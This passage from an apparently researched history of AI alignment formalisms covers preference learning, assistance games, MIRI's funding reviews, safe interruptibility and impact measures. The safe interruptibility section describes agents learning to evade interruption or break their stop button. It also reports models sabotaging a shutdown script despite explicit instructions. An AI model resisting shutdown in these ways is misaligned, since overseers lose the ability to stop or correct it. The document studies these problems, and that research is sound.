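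The last design counts adoption only outside the sponsor. A simple rule would exclude any use by people who share an employer or a grant with the formalism's originators. DeepSeek's preference reward models would then count as survival, but OpenAI's would not. Neither would Anthropic's use of RLHF, because two of the company's co-founders, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. The rule can't remove the effect of publicity, though, since DeepSeek's engineers also knew about ChatGPT.

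## Similar formalisms with different backing: preference learning and assistance games

Alignment research has two pairs of formalisms similar enough to compare, far fewer than Bikard's thousands of twin discoveries. Researchers in France and the United States trained agents on pairwise preferences about five years before OpenAI and DeepMind did. A group at Oregon State University defined a machine that helps a person with a hidden goal nine years before Berkeley researchers introduced assistance games. In both pairs, the later version had more prominent backers and became the standard reference in alignment, but only preference learning was later used to train commercial systems.

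### Preference learning before 2017

Reinforcement learning normally needs somebody to write a numerical reward. This is hard for a swarm of robots, because an engineer may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing what to reward each robot for. The engineer can still tell which of two attempts looks better. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) built a learning method on such judgments and tried it on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

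The next version came from the same group, at the French institute Inria and Université Paris-Sud. In the method of Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, the agent shows a new behaviour, an expert says whether it beats the best one so far, and the agent updates its estimate of what the expert likes. That estimate is a weighted sum,

$$U(u)=w_1u_1+w_2u_2+\dots+w_Du_D,$$

where $u_k$ is the share of time the robot spends in the $k$-th kind of situation. A clustering algorithm finds these situations in the robot's own sensor and motor readings. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training penalises each recorded choice by

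$$\max\{0,\;1-[U(\text{preferred})-U(\text{rejected})]\}.$$

The 2012 penalty is very close to the loss that RLHF takes from the Bradley–Terry model. If the preferred behaviour scores one point higher than the other, the 2012 penalty is 0 and the RLHF penalty is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the penalties are 2 and 1.31. Both depend only on the difference between the scores and push that difference in the same direction.

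APRIL's main novelty was how it chose which behaviour to show the expert. Suppose two sets of weights fit the expert's answers equally well, and the best behaviour so far is worth 5 under both. Showing a candidate worth 6 under both has an expected value of 6. Showing one worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second has an expected value of 7.5, because under the second the expert would reject it and keep the behaviour worth 5. The agent therefore shows the riskier candidate. APRIL approximates this calculation over all the weights that fit the answers.

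The method needed very few answers. Akrour and colleagues tested it on two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient. After about 15 rankings, it caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with much more information because it infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. But the rankings came from a formula instead of a human expert, so we can learn little from the experiments about how well the method works with real people.

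Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had the expert compare short clips instead of whole behaviours, because clips are easier to judge. They assumed that the expert has a target behaviour in mind and tends to prefer the clip closer to it. Their expert was also simulated, and they used four small, standard test problems, such as balancing a bicycle. On the car problem, 50 carefully chosen comparisons did as well as more than 500 random ones.

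A more general formalism, with no real counterpart in RLHF, appeared in the same year. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues objected to scoring every outcome on one scale. They cited an earlier cancer treatment study whose reward function scored a patient's death as −60. Their formalism allows two outcomes to be incomparable, as when one treatment shrinks the tumour more and another is less toxic. One policy beats another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to reach that outcome or something better. This is closer to how people judge, but it leaves many pairs of policies without a winner and gives gradient descent no single number to optimize.

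By 2014 the French group was also modelling the user's mistakes. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) assumes that a user never errs when the true difference $z$ between two behaviours is larger than a threshold $\delta$. For smaller differences, the user prefers the first behaviour with probability $(\delta+z)/2\delta$. If $\delta=2$ and the first behaviour is better by one point, that probability is 75%, compared with 73% under the Bradley–Terry model. The method solved several benchmark problems in a handful of interactions, and the group used it to program Nao, a small humanoid robot.

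### The 2017 version

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to perform eight simulated robotics tasks and play seven Atari games without access to the true reward. The reward model and the agent learned at the same time, while contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. The reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusted to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which limited the predicted probability of any choice to 95%.

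With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per Atari game, the results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the real score because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, it never passed the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The method could also teach behaviours that nobody had a reward function for. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

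Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm follows the "same basic approach" as Akrour's work of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting feedback closely follows Wilson's. They saw scale as their own contribution. The earlier French work dealt with small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, while theirs dealt with dozens of degrees of freedom and raw screen images. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time. They describe the earlier features as hand-coded, which is wrong at least for APRIL, whose features came from automatic clustering.

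### Sorting the changes

| Change | Before 2017 | In 2017 | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Whole behaviours, or short clips | Clips of one or two seconds | Trait, already available in 2012 |
| How the agent picks questions | Estimate of how useful each answer would be | Disagreement among three networks | Trait, weakened for the sake of scale |
| Learning algorithms and test tasks | Small control problems | Deep reinforcement learning on Atari and simulated robots | Timing |
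| Who answers | Mostly simulated experts | Paid contractors | Sponsor, though the cost was small |
| Form of the reward | Mostly weighted sums of features | Neural network | Trait and timing together |
| Engineering | Small academic groups | Staff of two laboratories | Sponsor and timing together |

The short clips account for much of the saving in human time, and they did not depend on OpenAI or DeepMind. The method for choosing questions got worse, at least by the standards of the earlier work. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it worked worse than picking clips at random. In his talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) listed this rule among the "concessions" that researchers made to get preference learning to work with deep networks.

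The concession made economic sense for a company. Christiano's team put the cost of 5,000 answers at about $36 at the US minimum wage, or roughly 0.7 cents each. Careful selection saved Wilson's group about 450 comparisons on the car problem, which is worth about $3 at that price but far more if every answer must come from the same busy person. Akrour now works on advising farmers on planting, watering and fertilising, and thinks the 500 or more judgments that current methods need are probably too many for that. He also points out that dividing the questions among several contractors defeats the purpose of a personalised system. The number of answers needed is therefore a property of the method itself, but whether that number is acceptable depends on who is paying and what for.

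Fürnkranz's partial order was also dropped. Contractors in 2017 could mark two clips as incomparable, and the system then left that pair out of its data. This discarded the judgments that the more general formalism was designed to keep, but did little harm on these tasks. This is modest evidence for the merit view, since the formalism that suited existing optimisers prevailed over the one that described people better.

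Timing explains the new tasks. Akrour's group was already using neural networks to control its agents in 2012, but the larger of its two networks had only 99 hidden neurons. The 2017 experiments relied on learning algorithms published in 2015 and 2016 and on test environments and software released in 2016. Christiano and colleagues described their work as part of a recent trend of scaling up reward learning, and cited papers from 2016 and 2017 that had done so for inverse reinforcement learning and imitation. Since several groups scaled up related methods within about a year, someone else would probably have scaled up this one soon.

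However, the two sponsors had helped create these favourable conditions. DeepMind had started the work on Atari and developed the algorithm that played the games in 2017, and OpenAI had released the test environments. A historian who attributes these tools to timing is therefore attributing the sponsors' own work to timing.

One Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour, so a hundred runs would have cost about $6,000. A university could have paid that, so the cost of the experiments themselves was probably not the obstacle. But the figure leaves out salaries and failed attempts, which may have been. Akrour finished his doctorate on preference-based reinforcement learning in 2014, then spent more than six years as a postdoctoral researcher, mainly on robotics and other aspects of reinforcement learning. He was still working mostly on those subjects when the preference-based approach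 took off. OpenAI could keep people on the problem and move them to language models when those improved.

The neural network reward is the hardest change to classify as merit or timing. It altered the formalism, since the score no longer had to be a weighted sum of features, but it became practical only with newer tools. The engineering is almost as hard to classify. The training procedure included many small fixes, such as collecting comparisons throughout training. When the team collected them only at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong without trying to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. A small academic group might have found the same fixes, but two laboratories full of specialists in deep reinforcement learning were more likely to.

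### Hidden goals and assistance games

In 2007 Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, set out a general model of a machine that watches a person and tries to reduce the effort the person needs to reach an unknown goal. They had in mind software for office workers and help for people with dementia. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in an article also called *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, developed this into the hidden-goal Markov decision process. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then introduced what researchers now call assistance games. The two definitions are very similar:

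| | Hidden-goal model | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| What only the person knows | A goal $g$ from a finite set | Reward parameters $\theta$ |
| What the machine sees | The state of the world and the person's actions | The same |
| Order of moves | The two take turns | Both move at each step |
| Whose reward counts | The person's | The person's |
| The person's behaviour | A fixed policy, given in advance | Part of the solution |

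Only the last row makes a deep difference. Write $\pi_H$ for the person's policy, $\pi_R$ for the machine's, and $J$ for the expected total reward. The older model solves

$$\max_{\pi_R}J(\pi_H,\pi_R)\quad\text{for a given }\pi_H,$$

whereas the assistance game solves

$$\max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_R}J(\pi_H,\pi_R).$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the hidden-goal model as a special case of their own model, and said that treating the person as a decision-maker is crucial for representing that person's incentive to teach.

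In their example, a person makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose $\theta=0.49$. Someone who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, and the robot takes this as a sign of near indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, anyone with $\theta$ between about 0.45 and 0.55 makes one of each.

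The hidden-goal model cannot produce this behaviour, because Fern and colleagues assumed that the person is unaware of the assistant. They considered this simplification adequate in many domains, and their experiments support that for simple tasks. Twelve graduate students played two computer games with an assistant. In one they crossed a grid by opening doors, and the assistant cut the number of actions they needed by just over half. A helper opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal 78%. In a third test, on records of people looking for folders on a computer, the average was 1.23 clicks with the assistant and 1.37 with an existing purpose-built tool.

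### How hard the problem is

Fern and colleagues proved that planning in the hidden-goal model is PSPACE-complete, even if actions have no random effects on the world. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem in which each clause of a long formula is a possible goal. The person and the assistant take turns setting the variables, with the person tossing a coin for each choice, and the assistant scores only if the hidden clause is true. Because the assistant learns nothing useful about the goal until the end, it can guarantee a score only by making every clause true however the coins fall.

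Real people are more informative than that, and Fern and colleagues themselves called such cases pathological. They also studied an easier version, in which the person acts competently and accepts useful help, and bad suggestions do no harm. In this version, a simple assistant that looks only one step ahead does almost as well as one that knows the goal. Its expected shortfall is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. For eight equally likely goals, the bound is $\log_2 8=3$, so on average the assistant misses at most three chances to help.

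Letting the person act strategically makes planning harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced their game to the problem of a single imaginary coordinator, who tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to every possible $\theta$. This was progress, because general cooperative games with private information are harder still. But with $|\Theta|$ possible values of $\theta$, the coordinator has to choose among

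$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|}\times|A_R|$$

instructions at each step, where $|A_H|$ and $|A_R|$ are the numbers of actions open to the person and the robot. With five actions each and ten goals, that is about 49 million. With twenty goals it is nearly 500 trillion. In 2018 Dhruv Malik and colleagues at Berkeley removed this exponential factor. The person already knows the goal, so their algorithm can find the person's best action for each goal separately.

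These results count against assistance games, but not decisively, because they concern exact solutions in the worst case. Finding the best possible weights for a neural network is also intractable in the worst case, but engineers train networks anyway because approximate solutions are good enough. For most of a decade, nobody knew whether approximate solutions would also be good enough for large assistance games.

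### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gave two reasons why assistance games had been limited to small problems. Planning under uncertainty about a person's goal seemed intractable, and the method, unlike RLHF, needs an accurate model of how people behave. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals, some of them artificial, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

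Their test was a building task in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Only the person sees a blueprint of the house. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each mistake loses one. If the assistant thinks a block belongs in an empty space with probability 0.7, placing one earns $0.7-0.3=0.4$ points on average. At a probability of 0.4, placing one loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to wait and watch.

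A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training most placements are wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing, and even the best-tuned version completed only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues separated guessing the goal from acting on the guess. They extended AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, with a network that predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The resulting assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. It built 27% of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

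To model people, the researchers recorded five volunteers building houses over 18 sessions, half of which included a human helper. A model that only imitated the volunteers built too slowly, and one that only maximised reward built too fast. A model that combined imitation with planning matched them well. When this model simulated the person, the new assistant saved about 65 actions out of 245, whereas an assistant trained to imitate the human helper saved about four.

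Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with it than when building alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a player had removed one or two wrong ones.

The successful version gave up part of what had made assistance games distinctive. Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the model of the person first and then trained the assistant to respond to it, as in the hidden-goal model. Their model of the person is more realistic than the one in the older work, since some of the data came from people who had a helper, but the modeled person does not choose a teaching strategy jointly with the machine. Christiano and colleagues had similarly restricted the person's role in their 2017 preference method, which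 they described as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can only state preferences.

The experiment also left out the most interesting comparison, which is with full RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run it because it usually compares single responses, and it is hard to say whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up. That is a fair reason, but it means the result shows an advantage over imitation, not over reward models. For language models, they propose that one model play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The judge would be scoring behaviour, so an assistance game for chatbots might still contain something very like a reward model.

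Timing accounts for part of the delay. The full method would have been hard to assemble much earlier, since AlphaZero appeared in 2017 and the technique that combined imitation with planning appeared in 2022. Because resources were limited, the team designed its test to be affordable for academic laboratories. Theoretical research has continued, including the two papers of July 2026 on efficient algorithms and on games that can be resolved in one step.

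### Comparing the pairs

Publication venue does not explain the outcomes. Akrour's papers appeared at the main European machine learning conference and at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest in the field. Wilson's work appeared at NeurIPS four years before assistance games did. Fern's group published at a leading general AI conference and then in a well-regarded journal.

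The earlier groups also had well-known funders. A European Union robotics project paid for Akrour's position in 2012, and the US defence research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the US Navy supported the work at Oregon State. But a research grant typically supports a few people for a few years, and the funder has no obligation to put the result into a product.

The two pairs also share researchers and funding. Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State helped develop early versions of both ideas, in the 2012 paper on preferences with Wilson and in the papers on assistance. Wilson et al. and Fern et al. acknowledge the same Navy grant. Preference learning reached commercial products through OpenAI and DeepMind and assistance games did not, so the standing of the original researchers cannot explain the difference. But the overlap means that the two pairs, like MIRI's three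 formalisms, are not fully independent cases.

Berkeley's reputation and its philanthropic grants probably helped assistance games acquire a research literature and a widely used name. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also added a strategic human and a new subject. They presented their game as a definition of the value alignment problem, two years after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had drawn attention to it. When Fern's group wrote about folders and kitchens, hardly anyone was looking for such a definition. Institutional support, the additions to the formalism or the timing could each explain why alignment researchers usually start from the 2016 paper.

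None of this brought assistance games into the training of commercial models. Academic backing seems to have been enough to support research and spread the vocabulary, but not to get the idea used, whereas preference learning came into use after two laboratories took it up. The laboratories may have chosen the more tractable idea. Christiano's team knew of assistance games in 2017 and developed a version in which the person only answers questions. But they were extending Akrour's method, so there is no sign that they tried the full game and rejected it.

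A laboratory could test this directly by training a language model with the method that Laidlaw and colleagues propose and comparing it with a model trained with RLHF at equal cost. If the proposed method did clearly worse, that would suggest that the formalism's own properties had kept it out of products. If it did better, the lack of a laboratory sponsor would look much more important, although that result would also depend on language models good enough to simulate the user, which did not exist in 2016.

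## Funded formal work that faded, and debate, which outlived its first sponsor

No laboratory was ever willing to build a product on assistance games. Logical induction, safe interruptibility and impact measures all had stronger backing, at least for a time. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, where researchers developed logical induction, about $14.6 million in general support between 2016 and 2020, and DeepMind staff worked on safe interruptibility and impact measures. Yet no known product uses any of the three. Debate lost the backing of the laboratory that proposed it, but people still work on it. If backing decided which formalisms survived, both outcomes need explaining.

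### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, whose research it found unusually hard to judge. It reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. One showed how a proof-checking program could reason about proofs much like its own. Three were about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that take too much computation to check. The fifth, logical induction, addresses the same problem, but MIRI had not yet written it up.

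Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student supplied outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its relevance to safety. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

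Logical induction received the least review of the five. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential, so no outside academic assessed it, and only Dewey and Christiano saw it presented. Open Philanthropy also skewed the selection by asking for work by newer staff, partly because Christiano might have contributed to the older results.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research. It compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. Its reasons for giving anything included doubt about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in describing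 the alignment problem, and the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. This forecast predates the outcome, so it is the kind of evidence needed to support the merit view.

### The reviews and MIRI's predictions

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, to predict them. Soares (2016) published his predicted probabilities in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. The table shows them beside the reviewers' reactions.

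| Paper | Forecast for outside reviewers (bad / "meh" / good) | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Apparently correct, but unexciting and slow to compute |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% / 57% / 8% | Little new, with gaps in the main proof |
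| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would be unimpressed, but he gave the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good reception. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), that paper's outside reviewer praised it, estimating that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the advisers agreed that the paper was impressive but rated it less promising than usual for safety, because the adviser expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than on proving theorems.

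Reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* objected to its algorithm's running time, which is doubly exponential in $n$, the number of rounds of refinement. At $2^{2^n}$ steps, five rounds take about four billion steps and ten take more than $10^{300}$. An adviser added that the guarantees concern what a system will believe eventually, whereas safety depends on what it does after a finite amount of thought. The adviser suggested studying real systems instead, citing double Q-learning, which changes a popular learning algorithm to correct its tendency to overestimate the value of its options.

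Soares accepted much of this. He agreed that research like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but thought that ordinary machine learning researchers would do it anyway. He saw the "doubly exponential" running time as progress, because earlier formalisms for ideal reasoning could not be computed at all.

The *Asymptotic Convergence* paper had the worst reception. One reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, and another thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. A reviewer also found steps in the main proof that did not follow as written, but suspected they could be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

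MIRI's best reply was that the two weak papers belonged together. One showed how to respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The other showed how to learn from patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of the ten digits in π. The obvious methods for these two tasks turned out to be incompatible, and trying to reconcile them led to logical induction. MIRI (2016) argued that this made the earlier papers more important than the reviewers had realised. MIRI had kept the later result confidential, so the reviewers could hardly have known this.

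MIRI had also warned that, without time for long discussions, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that is true, bad reviews are weak evidence. Suppose reviewers dislike 90% of weak papers and 80% of strong ones. A bad review then multiplies the odds that the work is weak by $0.9/0.8$, or 1.125, while a good one multiplies the odds that it is strong by $0.2/0.1$, or 2, so one good review outweighs five bad ones. The argument is convenient for MIRI, and an organisation that had made no progress could make it just as easily.

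### The advisers' own research

The four advisers had careers in the kind of research they preferred to MIRI's. Olah was then at Google Brain, Amodei at OpenAI, Christiano at Berkeley and Steinhardt at Stanford. They and two colleagues had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda for safety research on machine learning systems. Christiano and Amodei went on to develop RLHF at OpenAI, and Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

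When asked for better approaches than the one in *Asymptotic Convergence*, one adviser listed a paper by Christiano and several by Steinhardt, but called the list a very biased sample. The reviews are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether either man was recommending his own work. Dewey later put the chance that MIRI's approach would prove very helpful at around 10%. He said he doubted MIRI's agenda partly because he saw promise in training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback, an idea he took largely from Christiano's writing.

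But rivalry does not explain the pattern of opinion very well. Christiano had the most developed alternative of the four and was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Professors with no stake in AI safety were at least as harsh as the advisers. Dewey had also considered neglect by outsiders as an explanation. He believed MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy that philosophers had overlooked for social reasons, but he had found no comparable group of AI experts who had studied the rest of the agenda and admired it.

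The advisers' forecast about deep learning is harder to treat as neutral, because some of them helped bring about the condition it depended on. Amodei, for example, spent the following years scaling up language models. The forecast could still be right, but the people judging which formalisms suited the future had unusual power to shape it.

### Larger grants after one favourable review

Open Philanthropy's support then grew quickly.

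| Grant | Amount | Main stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | General considerations, despite strong doubts about the research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | A very positive outside review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years, including a later addition | Combined judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Combined judgments of the same committee |

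Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017 mainly because it had received an enthusiastic review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. It had previously found nobody with those qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now thought the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like an endorsement.

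How much that review should have counted depends on how many people Open Philanthropy had approached. With the invented numbers above, ten independent reviewers would include at least one enthusiast 65% of the time for weak work and 89% of the time for strong work. Finding at least one enthusiast would then multiply the odds that the work was strong by less than 1.4, instead of 2.

The review also settled a bet. After the 2016 verdict, a sceptic on an online forum had bet Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. Shulman won and chose MIRI as the charity that would receive the money.

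According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the 2017 grant covered about half of a cautious estimate of the institute's budget, and MIRI had to raise the rest elsewhere, which limited the funder's influence. Open Philanthropy's published reasons for later grants were very short. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* reports that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the sum. Its note on the $7.7 million grant gives the same explanation in almost the same words. Open Philanthropy therefore made its largest grants without a new public assessment of the mathematics.

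### MIRI's retreat from publishing and research

By the time of those larger grants, outsiders could read much less of MIRI's work. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. He explained that writing for outsiders took time and that insights about alignment might help people build dangerous systems sooner. He added that researchers who worried about this found it harder to think freely, and that they reported exploring a wider range of ideas in closed meetings.

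Soares expected the policy to make recruitment, outside criticism and fundraising harder. He thought MIRI could now accept these drawbacks, partly because money had become less of a constraint. The grants may therefore have reduced the audience for MIRI's mathematics by making the institute less dependent on persuading outsiders. About 71% of Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI came in 2019 and 2020, after MIRI adopted the policy.

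Logical induction was already public, so the policy could not hide it, and Scott Garrabrant continued to publish other theoretical work. But the policy removed the people best placed to explain the result, extend it and adapt it for engineers. Soares did not see this as a loss. He wrote that machine learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction" and were not supposed to. A few years earlier nobody could write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims. Logical induction was such a theory, so by his standard it had succeeded when it was published.

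MIRI's private programme aimed to find new foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, but *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports Soares's view that it had "largely failed". In 2024 Malo Bourgon announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. He expected alignment research to move too slowly to prevent disaster, and governments and the public had been more receptive than the institute had expected.

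That June the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to work independently. MIRI (2024) praised the team's work and explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such research producing significant results in time. They had come to doubt that anyone would finish the theory before systems built by deep learning became dangerous. The advisers' forecast in 2016 was similar, though they had doubted that the theory would apply to such systems. MIRI had good reason to defend its own research, so its change of mind is better evidence about timing than the advisers' opinion.

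Millions of dollars in grants did not bring logical induction into real systems. But the money mostly paid for salaries at a small institute, and much of the later funding went to other projects. Nobody hired a team of engineers to test whether a low-compute approximation to logical induction could improve a large model.

### Safe interruptibility

DeepMind's work was closer to real systems, and few organisations in 2016 could give a definition more publicity. That year, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, on how to stop a learning system without teaching it to avoid being stopped. The press called their answer a "big red button" or a kill switch for AI.

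Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying boxes outdoors and 7 for sorting them indoors. On half its trips outdoors, rain forces its owner to stop it, and it earns nothing. Its average outdoors falls to 5, so it learns to stay inside, although its owner wants the boxes carried. In other settings, the same bias would give a robot a reason to evade its owner or break its stop button.

Orseau and Armstrong modelled a stop as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. Let $\pi(a\mid h)$ be the probability that the agent would choose action $a$ after history $h$, and $\pi_I(a\mid h)$ the probability of that action under the person's override. What happens is a mixture:

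$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi_I(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

Here $I(h)$ indicates whether the person wants to interrupt, and $\theta_t$ is the chance that the interruption takes effect, which rises towards 1 slowly enough for the agent to keep learning. The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy $\pi$ still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions.

Some algorithms already had this property. Q-learning values each step as if the agent will act as well as possible afterwards, so forced stops leave its estimate for going outside at 10. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually came next, so forced stops lower its estimate to 5. Orseau and Armstrong found a simple modification that fixes this.

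The guarantee is narrower than the publicity suggested. It holds only in the limit of endless learning, a weakness it shares with logical induction. An agent that ignores interruptions also has no reason to keep the button working, so it may cut the button's wire if the wire lies on its fastest route. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that the original condition is not enough when several agents learn together, because stopping one changes what the others experience. The paper proposes a new condition, under which agents discard experiences that interruptions have affected.

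Later changes in technology made the result less relevant. Developers usually train language models with methods that learn from the model's own recent attempts and the rewards they received. These methods count an interrupted attempt as a poor one, and in that respect they are closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning.

The problem has become more pressing. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported that some OpenAI models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down during a task, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Researchers now mostly study such behaviour by running experiments on finished models, under names such as "corrigibility" and "shutdown resistance". The 2016 definition got a week of headlines because DeepMind was famous, but it described a kind of learner that the industry then largely stopped building.

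### Impact measures

The first problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was how to keep a machine from causing side effects its designers had not thought to forbid. A cleaning robot that earns points for speed may knock over a vase if nobody has told it that vases matter. An impact measure is a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings. The subject had influential backers from the start, since Open Philanthropy's four advisers had helped set the agenda and the funder wanted to support work on it.

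Victoria Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) proposed relative reachability in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. Let $R(x;s)$ be a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the faster the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$. If $x$ is the present state and $x'$ is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\{0,\;R(x';s)-R(x;s)\},$$

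where $S$ is the set of all states. Suppose there are 100 states, 40 of which need an intact vase. Breaking it cuts the reachability of those 40 from about 1 to 0, so the penalty is about 0.4. Moving the vase to another shelf costs almost nothing, because the agent can move it back.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, gave the agent a set of extra goals and penalised any change in its ability to achieve them. In averaged form, the penalty for action $a$ is

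$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_i$ is how well the agent could do on goal $i$ afterwards and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. An action that raises this value from 5 to 9 costs as much as one that lowers it to 1. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from gaining power as well as from doing damage. Tadepalli and Hadfield-Menell had already helped to develop the hidden-goal model and the assistance game, so this is another case with overlapping researchers.

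The extra goals can be almost arbitrary. Turner and two colleagues later found that a single randomly generated goal was enough to reduce side effects in SafeLife, a set of test environments from the industry-backed Partnership on AI. Philanthropic grants supported Turner's work, and DeepMind publicised Krakovna's on its safety blog.

Both groups had trouble deciding what to compare the world with. If the comparison is with the starting state, an agent beside a restaurant's conveyor belt will stop a customer from eating the sushi, because eating it changes the world irreversibly. If the comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt may collect its reward and put the vase back, so that it breaks as it would have anyway. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the incentive to put the vase back, but can miss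 damage that appears later.

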